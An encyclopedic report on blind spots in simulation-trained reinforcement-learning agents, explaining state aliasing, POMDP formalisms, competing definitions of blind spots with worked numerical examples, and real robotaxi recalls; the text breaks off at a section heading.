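# Blind spots from incomplete state representations in simulation-trained agents

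## Training in a simulator and acting in the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Developers usually train the agent in a simulator, an artificial environment where it can practice before acting in the world. This can lead to a type of error called a blind spot, which occurs when the simulator leaves out a distinction that matters in the world. The agent learns to represent its situation without that distinction, so even after a perfect record in training, it makes the same serious mistake every time the distinction comes up.

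The standard example comes from *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft. An imagined driving simulator has everything an agent needs to learn how to steer, turn and stop, but no emergency vehicles. An agent trained there drives well, but then it meets an ambulance on a real road. Its input describes nearby vehicles by features such as distance, speed, size and color, and nothing in it distinguishes an ambulance from a large white van. The agent therefore continues at the speed limit, as it should near a van, instead of pulling over and stopping. It will make the same mistake at the next ambulance. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, MIT CSAIL's news account of the research, uses a big white car instead of a van. The ambulance there has its lights flashing and its siren on, but the agent's car lacks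 the sensors to tell the two vehicles apart.

### Why the practice happens in a simulator

After each action, a reinforcement learner receives a reward and sees what happened next, but nobody tells it which action would have been best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as the main difference from learning on labeled examples. The agent has to find out by trying actions, including bad ones. With a car or a robot arm, this is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, say training stays mostly inside simulators for similar reasons, because real data are scarce and the consequences of harmful actions are unacceptable.

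Modern simulators also save time by running thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time. They can repeat an experiment exactly, which no physical robot can do. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) credits this kind of training for four-legged robots that walk over difficult terrain and racing drones that beat human champions.

Agents built on large language models, which browse websites, write code or operate a phone, now train in much the same way. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) names cost, safety and data privacy as the obstacles to training them in real environments. *PhoneBuddy* (2026) notes that real apps behave faithfully but are hard to reset after each attempt and to check for success, so it combines training in real apps with training in mock ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld*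 (2026) uses a language model as the simulator to generate the environment's responses. Agents that practiced on its simulated web searches did better than agents that practiced on a live search engine, but the advantage shrank when the simulating model's initial description of the situation had too little detail.

### States, actions, rewards and values

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out the standard vocabulary in full. At each time step the agent receives the state, s, which describes its situation, and chooses an action, a. One step later it receives a reward, r, which is a single number, and the next state. For the driving agent, the state might be a list of state features: its own lane, the distance to the next vehicle, and that vehicle's speed and size. The actions might be to keep speed, brake, change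 lane or pull over, and the reward might be +1 for every step of progress and a large negative number for a collision.

What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the long-run sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 10.

A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, so that π(s) is the action it takes in state s. (A policy can also assign probabilities to several actions.) The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. If it follows the best possible policy afterwards, the value carries a star, and the following equation ties it to the values of the states that come next:

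Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q\*(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each next state. When T and R are known, a computer can find the Q-values by setting them all to zero and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until they barely change. Q-learning, a common training method, estimates the same values from experience. The best action in any state is the one with the highest Q-value, and the difference between two actions' Q-values is the value lost by taking the worse one. If pulling over for an ambulance were worth 8 and driving on were worth −40, driving on would lose 48.

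A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, (S, A, T, R). Transitions can be highly random, but the agent always knows its current state. The process is named for the Markov property, which means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of everything that follows, and earlier history adds no further information. Sutton and Barto advise reading this as a requirement on the state more than on the environment. The state must contain everything that makes a difference to the future, so whoever or whatever process selects the features is responsible for including it. Lane, distance, speed and size may meet this requirement in a simulator without ambulances, but they don't on a real road, where two situations with identical values for these features can require opposite actions.

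When an agent cannot tell what state it is in, researchers use the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by adding to the MDP a set of observations, Ω, and an observation function, O, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. What happens still depends on the state, but the agent receives only the observation.

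An agent built to treat its task as a POMDP can make up for some of this by remembering. It keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state, and updates it after each step. In an example from the same paper, a robot stands in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each of the identical squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares one, two and four. After a second move east, still without the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot now has a good estimate of its location, even though it cannot tell the three squares apart by sight. But the calculation needs a list of the possible states and a model of how each behaves. An agent from the ambulance-free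 simulator has no entry for "ambulance" on its list, so it cannot assign one a probability.

### One set of features, two environments

The 2018 paper describes the mismatch simply as a many-to-one map: several real states correspond to each simulator state. Two years later, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, restated it with the two processes just defined. With slightly shortened symbols, and a zero for the simulator's versions, the arrangement is:

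- The simulator is an MDP, (Ω, A, T₀, R₀). The agent sees its state completely.
- The world is a POMDP, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). The agent sees the true state s only as the observation O(s).

The agent still describes everything in the world with the features it had in training, so the simulator's states are the observations it receives in the world, and the set Ω appears in both lines. The agent learns a policy π from Ω to A in the simulator and then runs it unchanged in the world, so in real state s it takes the action π(O(s)). When the ambulance and the van give the same observation, which is called state aliasing, the agent takes the same action for both.

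For simplicity, the setup assumes that the same actions are available in both environments and that the observation function is deterministic, so a given real state always looks the same to the agent. The 2020 paper also describes the agent's state space as a subset of the real one, which is best read as meaning that the agent's representation has fewer features than the true state. An oracle, which can be a person or a system with better sensors, sees the true state s and can give feedback on the agent's actions.

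A feature can be absent for two reasons. In the 2018 and 2020 papers it is unobserved, meaning that the agent's input does not contain it. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, assume instead that the agent perceives many features and has learned to ignore most of them. Their agent trained in a simulator with cars and trucks, where it learned to avoid the cars and to be cautious around the trucks. The features that would have identified an ambulance never affected the reward, so the policy came to depend on other features and ignored these. On the road both agents drive past the ambulance, but only the agent that ignores the feature has the information it would need to do better.

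### How a simulator can differ from the world

A missing feature is one of many differences between a simulator and the world. Da and colleagues sort these differences by the part of the MDP they affect: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the state changes, and what earns reward.

Dynamics, the T of the formulas, has probably had the most attention in robotics. Simulators treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid and friction as simple. They rarely model the drop in battery voltage under load, so a real motor delivers less torque than the simulated one. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that a policy may score well in simulation by exploiting such inaccuracies. Actions cause similar problems because a simulated command usually takes effect at once, while a real one takes effect after a delay. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes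 a similar problem for language-model agents, which are trained with software services that succeed immediately and then have to use real ones that time out or return partial answers.

The reward function can also be wrong. Designers write it for the simulator and may leave out cases that occur only in the real world. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to value only correct answers and ignores delays and fees for the tools it uses.

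Many differences in observation are differences in quality, where glare in a camera image or noise in a distance reading degrades a feature the agent knows. Liu and colleagues describe a different kind in tests of agents that had to call software tools. When users' requests were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese where the tool expected English. The agent's input isn't missing information in such a case, because it shows which language the request is in.

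This report covers a case narrower than any of these groups, in which the state features themselves are insufficient. Every sensor may work as it did in the simulator and every feature may have its correct value, yet the features do not distinguish two situations that need different actions. This gap can look like an error in the dynamics or the reward. If vehicles are described only by the agent's features, large white vans on real roads sometimes run red lights, and driving on beside one sometimes carries a heavy penalty. An engineer could try to correct the simulator's numbers for vans, but no single number is right for all of them, because the true one depends on which vehicle it is. Domain randomization, a common remedy for wrong dynamics, trains the agent across many randomly varied versions of a simulator, but for the same reason it does not by itself supply the missing distinction.

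Overall scores are a poor guide to this kind of error. The usual measure of the gap is the policy's score in the simulator minus its score in the world, on the same metric. Suppose an ordinary trip scores 50, a trip on which the agent obstructs an ambulance scores −50, and one trip in a thousand involves an ambulance. The average then drops from 50 in the simulator to 49.9 in the world. Aljalbout and colleagues are right that a policy can transfer well from a simulator that is far from exact, and this would be an excellent transfer by the standards of robotics, but the agent would still fail with every ambulance it met.

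### From classifiers to agents

Research on such errors began with classifiers. Between 2015 and 2017 it dealt with their unknown unknowns, the cases that a model gets wrong with high confidence. Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research co-wrote a 2017 paper on finding these cases, and in 2018 they helped extend the question to reinforcement learning. The papers of 2019 and 2020 followed. In 2021, *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, by Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, described an observer who knows the true state and tries to work out which features someone else is missing. Roboticists continued to study the wider gap between simulator and world, which Da and colleagues and Aljalbout and colleagues each surveyed in 2025. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed the same framework for language-model agents and complained that developers of these agents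 have been treating a known problem as a new one.

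## How a missing feature makes different states look the same

The driving agent receives the same distance, speed, size and color for the ambulance and the white van, so it takes the same action for both. This problem is called state aliasing. More training can change the action, but only for both vehicles at once.

### What the missing feature costs

How much this matters depends on what each vehicle calls for and how often each one turns up. Take these costs for a single encounter:

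| | Van | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 100 |
| Pull over | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the share of ambulances among all the vehicles that look this way to the agent. Driving on costs 100p on average, and pulling over costs 1 − p. Pulling over is therefore better only when

1 − p < 100p, which means p > 1/101.

The agent should drive past every such vehicle until about one in a hundred is an ambulance, even though a mistake with an ambulance is a hundred times worse than a mistake with a van. At p = 0.005, or one in 200, the average loss per encounter is 0.5 for driving on and 0.995 for pulling over. An agent that could tell the two apart would lose nothing, because each column of the table contains a zero, so the whole 0.5 is due to the missing feature. This average comes from losing 100 in one encounter out of 200 and nothing in the rest.

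For any p, the agent's average loss per encounter is the smaller of 100p and 1 − p. This loss peaks at about 0.99, when p is 1/101, and falls on either side. On a street outside a hospital where half of these vehicles are ambulances, the agent should pull over every time. It again loses an average of 0.5 per encounter, this time because it stops needlessly for vans.

### Perceptual aliasing in 1991

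The older name for this problem, perceptual aliasing, comes from Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. They were building a program that learned to rearrange colored blocks, and they deliberately limited its input because most details of a scene are irrelevant to the task, and a learner that tracks them all faces an enormous number of states. The program could point two markers at objects. Its entire input was 20 bits, most of which described the marked objects, including their color, their shape, and how many blocks were stacked on top of them. When the markers rested on similar blocks in two different piles, both piles produced the same 20 bits.

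Merging states is often useful. A driving agent loses nothing by treating a red van and a blue van as the same, and it learns faster because experience with one carries over to the other. Whitehead and Ballard call a merged state "consistent", meaning harmless, when the same action is best in every real state it represents and has the same value in each. The van and the ambulance fail the first requirement. The second is easier to overlook, and their best-known example shows what happens when only that one fails.

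Seven squares, numbered 0 to 6, lie in a row, with a goal just past square 6. The agent can step left or right, and it receives 5,000 for entering the goal and nothing for any other step. With a discount factor of 0.8, square 6 is worth 5,000 and square 5 is worth 4,000. The values keep falling with distance from the goal, to 2,048 for square 2 and less for squares 1 and 0. Now suppose squares 2 and 5 look the same to the agent. This seems harmless, since stepping right is best in every square.

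Whitehead and Ballard started the learner on the best policy, with an occasional random step, and let it estimate the values. Its estimate for the merged square fell between 2,048 and 4,000 because it was averaging over two places. If it visits both equally often, one-step Q-learning values the merged square at about 2,690, square 4 at about 2,150 and square 3 at about 1,720. To an agent on square 3, the square behind then looks better than the one ahead. The merged square is a good place to be on average, but stepping back from square 3 always leads to square 2, which is five steps from the goal.

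Once the policy could change, it moved away from the best one and did not settle. As the agent turned back more often, it reached square 5 less often, so the merged value dropped and stepping right became attractive again. The agent then reached square 5 more often, the value rose, and the cycle repeated. The only randomness in this example is the agent's exploration. The agent can identify five of the seven squares, but it still gets some of those five wrong because their values depend on the merged one.

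### What a policy without memory can do

Three years later, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, asked how well an agent can do with a memoryless policy, which chooses actions based only on the current observation. Their main example has two hidden states that look identical to the agent, and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the second state, while B gives −R and leaves it where it is. In the second state, B gives R and moves the agent back to the first, while A gives −R and leaves it where it is.

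An agent that can see the state alternates correctly and earns R at every step, for a return of R/(1 − γ). An agent that cannot see it, and always chooses A, earns R at most once and then gets stuck, paying R forever. Always choosing B has the same problem. The gap between seeing and not seeing is

2γR/(1 − γ),

and since R can be as large as one likes, so can the loss from confusing just two states. Singh and colleagues used this to reject the hope that ordinary reinforcement learning would degrade gracefully as its view of the state got slightly worse.

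An agent that picks A or B with equal probability at each step gains R half the time and loses R half the time, so its average reward is zero. This is better than always choosing the same action if γ is above one half. Below that, the best fixed action does better because its single early reward outweighs the later losses. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 for an agent that sees the state, −8 for the best fixed action and 0 for random choice. Strictly alternating between A and B returns at least 8, since the agent loses at most once, on the first step, but it requires the agent to remember its last action.

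Chance helps in this example because the agent's actions change the hidden state, and a fixed action traps it in the wrong one. The ambulance is different, because pulling over does not turn an ambulance into a van. If the agent pulls over with probability q, its average cost is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)100p.

The expected loss is linear in q, so it is always lowest at one end, where the agent either always pulls over or never does. At p = 0.005, deciding by coin flip gives an expected loss of about 0.75 per encounter, compared with 0.5 for always driving on.

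Later work shows that randomness helps in some problems but barely matters in others. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) includes an example with three hidden states and a single observation, where the best memoryless policy randomizes, picking the second of two actions about 39% of the time. In another example, the agent can see only whether its position is odd or even. An agent that uses its full history scores 10, the best fixed memoryless policy scores 4.022, and adding randomness makes a negligible difference.

 

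*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that the amount of aliasing limits how much randomness a memoryless policy can need, whatever the rewards are. In *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025), Van Zuijlen and Antunes doubt that random policies have a general advantage, and they prefer fixed ones where safety and predictability are essential. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, whether it is random or fixed. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan proposed a learning method for random policies in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, but it guarantees only a local maximum, meaning a policy that no small change improves.

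### Why the simulator gives no warning

Singh and colleagues also proved what Q-learning converges to when states are aliased, provided that the agent explores in a fixed way throughout. (The learner of 1991 kept changing its behavior, and with it the mix of squares behind the merged one.) For an observation o and an action a, the result is

Q(o, a) = Σ P(s | o, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o′ | s, a) max Q(o′, a′)].

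The first sum runs over the real states s that produce the observation o, and P(s | o, a) is how often s is the true state during training when the agent observes o and takes action a. The learned value is an average weighted by these frequencies. If nothing after the encounter matters, driving on has a value of −100p and pulling over has a value of −(1 − p).

In a simulator without ambulances, p is 0. Driving on is worth 0, pulling over is worth −1, and the expected loss from the missing feature, the smaller of 100p and 1 − p, is also 0. The learned policy is optimal there. Even an agent with perfect sensors and unlimited memory could not beat it, so no test inside the simulator can reveal that anything is missing. Longer training only brings the estimates closer to 0 and −1, which are correct for the simulator but wrong for the road.

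Measuring the agent's uncertainty doesn't help either. Two common methods are to train several copies of the value estimator from different random starting points and compare their estimates, or to switch off random parts of a neural network and see how much its output changes. Some robots use such measures to slow down in unfamiliar places. These measures work when an unfamiliar situation produces an unfamiliar input. But the ambulance produces an input that the agent may have met ten thousand times, always without a penalty, so the copies' estimates agree and the agent drives on with full confidence. In their 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such uncertainty estimates misleading for this reason. They make the same point about novelty detection, which looks for cases unlike the training data but can't recognize them without the features that make them different.

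Experience on real roads would eventually show that the same input can lead to very different costs, but it may take a while. At p = 0.005, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 such vehicles are all vans, in which case the measured spread in cost is zero. Whitehead and Ballard had a similar problem when they tried to detect merged states by the variance of their returns. The real states behind an input don't occur equally often, so the returns can vary little even when the input is badly inconsistent.

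Suppose the agent meets an ambulance, receives a penalty of 100 and updates its policy. The only change it can make is to pull over for every large white vehicle, which raises its average penalty from 0.5 to 0.995. With other penalties the change might be worth making, but pulling over would still be wrong for one of the two vehicles.

### Unobserved and ignored features

So far the agent's input has contained nothing that distinguishes the two vehicles. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assumed this kind of unobserved feature in 2018. Retraining on the same input, even with thousands of real ambulances, cannot bring the penalty below 0.5 per encounter. The agent needs another sensor, or help from someone who can see the difference. It can still learn from its existing features where to be careful. The 2018 paper assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent has, as ambulances do with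 size and color. An agent could learn that large white vehicles are risky and small red ones are not, without learning which of the white ones are ambulances.

In the 2019 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the input includes the feature, but the policy doesn't use it. The feature may never vary in training. For example, a detector for flashing lights reads zero throughout a simulator that has no emergency vehicles, so the learner never finds out what a reading of one would mean. Or the feature may vary without affecting the reward, as the color of the trees does, so the learner has no reason to use it. Either way, the policy takes the same action in two situations with different inputs.

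A much better repair is possible when the agent senses the missing feature but ignores it. If the agent starts using the flashing lights, it can hold separate values for white vehicles with and without them, and the loss of 0.5 can fall to zero without new hardware. The agent needs experience from outside the simulator, since the simulator contains no example of why the lights matter. It also has to choose its features carefully. A detector that compares the full input with the training data would flag unfamiliar trees as well as the lights, and the 2019 paper warns that such detectors would raise many false alarms. Later sections cover methods for picking out the feature that matters.

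Engineers can often tell whether a policy fails to use a feature or never receives it by comparing all the sensor data recorded near an ambulance with the data recorded near a van. If the recordings differ reliably, the input contains a difference that the policy doesn't use. If they don't, the feature is unobserved. Installing a microphone turns the siren from an unobserved feature into an unused one, because it is now in the input but the old policy doesn't use it.

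### When memory or a second look can help

An agent that cannot tell two states apart now may be able to do so by remembering what came before. Suppose that the surrounding cars moved aside a few seconds earlier in 80% of cases with an ambulance, but in only 5% of cases with a van. This clue is 16 times as likely with an ambulance, so at p = 0.005 it raises the odds of an ambulance from 1:199 to 16:199, a probability of about 7%. That is far above the threshold of 1/101, so the agent should pull over. If it pulls over whenever it remembers the clue and drives on otherwise, its average penalty falls from 0.5 to about 0.15. A much weaker clue would also help, because at this p any clue more than about twice as likely with an ambulance as with a van changes the best action.

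The agent has to remember far enough back, though. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees which way it will have to turn at the far end, then walks down a corridor of 2n identical cells. If it remembers at most the last 2n observations and actions, it no longer knows which way to turn when it reaches the junction, and its average return is 0. With a longer memory, it can earn the full reward of 1 every time.

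Training also has to reward the agent for using what it remembers. In the ambulance-free simulator, the odds of an ambulance are zero, and they stay zero when multiplied by 16. Cars may move aside there for other reasons, but remembering that they did never improves the agent's reward. An agent given memory before simulator training therefore has information about some features it couldn't observe before, but it learns to ignore that information and still needs experience with real ambulances before it can benefit.

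Sometimes the history contains no clue. If every sequence of observations is exactly as likely with an ambulance as with a van, whatever the agent does, its estimate stays at p however long it watches. Theorists have studied how far a problem must be from this extreme before learning becomes practical. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, note that learning under partial observability can take exponentially many samples in the worst case. They prove that a manageable number is enough when observations carry sufficient information about the hidden states, a condition they call weakly revealing. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) applies this condition to several consecutive observations when a single one carries too little information. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient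 Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight*, require only that different hidden states produce different distributions of observations, but their learner must be able to collect extra observations of the same states after each episode. The ambulance and the van don't meet even this weaker condition, because their observations have the same distributions.

Memory benchmarks tend, reasonably, to leave out cases where the agent's history holds no clues to the missing information. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) selects tasks in which better handling of hidden information clearly improves performance. A high score on these tasks shows that an agent can find and use clues in its history, but it isn't evidence of how the agent will perform when there are none.

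The other remedy is to have the agent gather more views before it acts. Whitehead and Ballard gave their block-moving program perceptual actions, which moved a marker without touching any block. Before each physical move, the program took four perceptual actions, collected the resulting views of the scene, and acted on the view with the highest estimated value. If that estimate was higher than the outcome of the next step justified, the program treated the view as possibly merged and reset its value to zero. In a world without randomness, merged views are eventually overestimated and reset, while consistent ones can keep their values. But the method depends on every real state having at least one consistent view. For example, pointing the same camera at an ambulance from four angles doesn't help if all four views fit a van equally well.

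Checking also takes time, so the agent has to learn that it is worthwhile. At p = 0.005, a check that always identifies the vehicle, such as lowering a window to listen for a siren, is worth up to 0.5 per encounter. In the simulator, the same check takes time but has no benefit, so an agent trained there learns not to make it.

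## What counts as a blind spot

State aliasing can be harmless, but it causes an error when the agent's action is wrong for one of the situations that look alike. Researchers have defined this condition in two ways, which give the same result for the ambulance but differ in some other cases.

### Two definitions

The papers of 2018 and 2020 start from an oracle's judgment of single actions. An "acceptable function", A(s, a), equals 0 if action a is acceptable in the real state s, and 1 if it is not. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues called an action acceptable when its value fell within a margin δ of the best action's value in that state, though they allow an oracle to judge by other rules. An observation o is then a blind spot if

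some real state s has O(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

The agent has a blind spot at o if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look like o, no matter how many harmless states look the same.

In 2019, Ramakrishnan and colleagues defined blind spots as regions of real states where the agent makes systematic, costly errors. With shortened symbols, every state s in such a region satisfies

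Q\*(s, π\*(s)) − Q\*(s, π(s)) > ε.

The left side is the value lost in the real world by taking the learned action instead of the best one, and ε is a threshold. To count as blind spots, errors that satisfy the inequality must also form clusters and come from features that the agent is missing because the simulator was incomplete. The same inequality defines the blind spots of a human helper, such as a driver with little experience of roads full of large trucks.

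If δ and ε are equal, both definitions give the same result for a single action in a single state, but they differ in what they mark as a blind spot. Under the 2020 definition, the blind spot is the observation that the ambulance and the van share, so the agent is at a blind spot whenever it meets a large white vehicle, while under the 2019 definition the blind spot includes only the encounters with ambulances. This difference fits the kind of missing feature assumed in each paper, which is unobserved in 2020 and ignored in 2019.

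They also differ about causes. The 2020 formula doesn't mention any, so it covers an agent that runs red lights because its training ended too early, even if no two states look alike. Ramakrishnan and colleagues at first avoided this by assuming the agent's policy was optimal in the simulator. When they dropped the assumption, the agent identified more states as blind spots. In the 2019 setup, only a missing feature can cause a blind spot, because the simulator and the world have the same transition probabilities and rewards, and the agent acts optimally in every state the simulator contains.

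Outside such a setup, listing the acceptable actions for each real state behind an observation can help find the cause. If no action is on every list, any fixed choice fails in at least one state, and the agent needs a way to distinguish between the states. If some action is on every list, the agent could have acted acceptably with the features it had, so the fault lies in what it learned. For an agent that ignores part of its input, the lists should cover the states that its policy does not distinguish.

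### Hard cases

Whether an observation is a blind spot can depend on the size of the margin. In the earlier example, pulling over for a van has a cost of 1 and driving past an ambulance has a cost of 100. With a margin below 1, driving on is the only acceptable action near a van, and pulling over is the only one near an ambulance, so the observation is a blind spot whichever action the agent learns. With a margin of at least 1 but below 100, pulling over is acceptable for both vehicles. An agent that drives on still has a blind spot, but it could remove it by always pulling over, without a new sensor. With a margin of 100 or more, both actions are acceptable for both vehicles, so there is no blind spot.

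In the middle range, for example when one such vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, always pulling over removes the blind spot but nearly doubles the average loss. That may be acceptable, since the definitions concern large single losses rather than averages. But a very strict margin makes the concept useless for safety, because choosing a lane that is one second slower would also count as a blind spot.

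If only one large white vehicle in a million is an ambulance, the observation is still a blind spot under the 2020 definition, even though the average loss from driving on is only 0.0001 per encounter. Someone who watched 100,000 encounters would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept this consequence. No number of good reports can prove that an observation is safe, because a single reliable report of an unacceptable action would prove that it is a blind spot.

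Taken literally, though, the condition covers much of ordinary driving. Almost any view of a parked car is consistent with a real state in which a child is about to run out from behind it. For each observation, the blind-spot model estimates the probability that some bad state could produce it, not the probability that the agent is in such a state now. Someone who knows about ambulances would put the first probability at 1 for the white vehicle and the second at one in a million. An agent needs the second probability and the size of the possible loss to decide whether asking for help is worthwhile.

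The 2019 definition requires a cluster of bad states, which seems to exclude a single one, but the paper sets no minimum size. An ambulance at 20 meters and the same ambulance at 21 meters can be one state or two, depending on how finely one describes the world, so counting states wouldn't settle the matter. A better test is whether the bad states have something in common that a feature could capture. This test would include ambulances, even if they are rare, but might exclude a freak coincidence.

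Sometimes no action is safe. Suppose the agent is so close to an ambulance that braking is worth −80, swerving −85 and driving on −100. With a margin of 10, braking and swerving are both acceptable, although both end in a crash. The definitions compare an action with the best one available, so an agent that brakes has no blind spot at that moment. It may have had one a few seconds earlier, when slowing down was worth −1 and keeping speed −80. An oracle who rejects every harmful action would mark the later moment as a blind spot whatever the agent did, and adding features to the agent's state representation could not change that.

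Finally, a better reward would have prevented some errors. Suppose a simulator includes ambulances with flashing lights, but its designers forgot to penalize blocking an ambulance. The agent sees the lights and drives on. This error satisfies the 2020 formula, because acceptability depends on the real reward. It can't arise in the 2019 setup, where both environments share one reward. The agent has also learned to ignore the lights, because they never affected its reward, so its policy treats the ambulance and the van the same way. The error therefore involves both a wrong reward and an ignored feature. An engineer needs to know whether adding the penalty and retraining would fix it. That would work here, but not in a simulator without ambulances, where the penalty would never apply.

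### Errors that look similar

A blind spot is a systematic region where the simulation and the real world don't match, and the agent may visit it often. Ramakrishnan and colleagues distinguish blind spots from outliers, which are training examples far from all the others, and from novel inputs, which are unlike anything in training.

A novelty detector that uses the agent's own features can't flag the ambulance, and the proof takes one line. Let f be any measure of strangeness that the detector computes from an observation. If the ambulance s₁ and the van s₂ look the same, then

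O(s₁) = O(s₂), and therefore f(O(s₁)) = f(O(s₂)).

The detector must give the ambulance and the white van the same score, which is low because white vans were common in training. An engineer can lower the alarm threshold until the ambulance sets it off, but then every white van will too. Any method that works from the same observation has this problem.

A blind-spot model can't tell the two vehicles apart either, but feedback from an oracle can teach it to treat both with caution. A novel input, by contrast, may need no caution. For example, a bright pink van is new to the agent, but driving past it is still correct.

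Neither definition of a blind spot mentions confidence, so a low-confidence error can count as one. For example, an agent that values a left turn at 5.1 and a right turn at 5.0 may choose wrongly, but the near tie warns that the choice is doubtful. The typical blind spot, though, is a confident error, like the unknown unknowns of classifiers.

Slips are also different from blind spots. A driver who knows to pull over for ambulances might fumble it about once in 50 encounters, while an agent with a blind spot will fail in all 50. Both definitions are based on the action the policy selects, so a slip in carrying out that action doesn't count. People have blind spots and also make slips, which complicates learning from their demonstrations.

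Wrong dynamics are harder to distinguish from missing features, because they also lead the agent to make the same mistake confidently every time. Suppose a car stops within 30 meters in the simulator but needs 40 on real roads. The agent always brakes too late, which satisfies the 2020 formula, but braking earlier would work in every real state, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish between states it currently treats as the same. If the car needs the extra distance only on wet roads, and the agent can't tell wet from dry, the same mistake may come from a missing feature.

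Real cases are seldom this easy to classify. In December 2023, a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made contact with a pickup truck that was being towed backwards in Phoenix. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo described the hazard as an incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion. That description suggests wrong dynamics, but features that didn't distinguish towed trucks from driven ones could also lead to the same prediction.

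NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* covers a May 2024 collision with a wooden utility pole. The fault looks more like a wrong penalty than a missing distinction. According to The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher 'Damage Score'*, Waymo's remedy changed how much damage the software expected from hitting such a pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, then slow down without stopping. The system had the relevant feature but responded badly to it. A 2026 recall over closed freeway construction zones comes closer to a missing distinction, since NHTSA lists a planned software update to detect when the car is in one.

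### Negative side effects

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended one. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes such effects to models that leave out part of the environment, and names simulators as one source. Many blind spots cause negative side effects. For example, the car that fails to pull over still reaches its destination, but it delays an ambulance.

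Some examples of blind spots are consistent with a missing state feature. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and caught hold of it. Another example is a self-driving car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand gestures. In both cases, the machine cannot tell a familiar situation from one that calls for a different action.

Other side effects occur even when the state description is complete. A robot pushing a box along a corridor may observe the scratch it leaves on the wall but have no information that people dislike scratches. A car may sense a puddle and the pedestrians beside it, yet drive through at full speed because its objective includes travel time but not wet clothes. A penalty for scratches or splashes could correct these errors without any new features.

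If the car sensed the puddle but not the pedestrians, a penalty alone would leave it with the ambulance problem, because it could only slow down for every puddle or for none. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that an agent learning from outside feedback may need to observe only the conditions that trigger a side effect, not the effect itself. The car has to detect the pedestrians, but not whether they got wet. The researchers also warn that several ways of reducing side effects, including penalties for changing the environment, rely heavily on the agent's state representation. These methods are therefore weakest where features are missing.

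A negative side effect can also be unavoidable, in which case it doesn't imply a blind spot. If every road to the destination has puddles, even the best policy for the trip splashes someone, and an agent that follows that policy loses no value. An agent can also have a blind spot without causing side effects. For example, if it can't tell a closed road from an open one, it may lose twenty minutes on every trip without harming anybody else.

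### Stopped emergency vehicles and school buses

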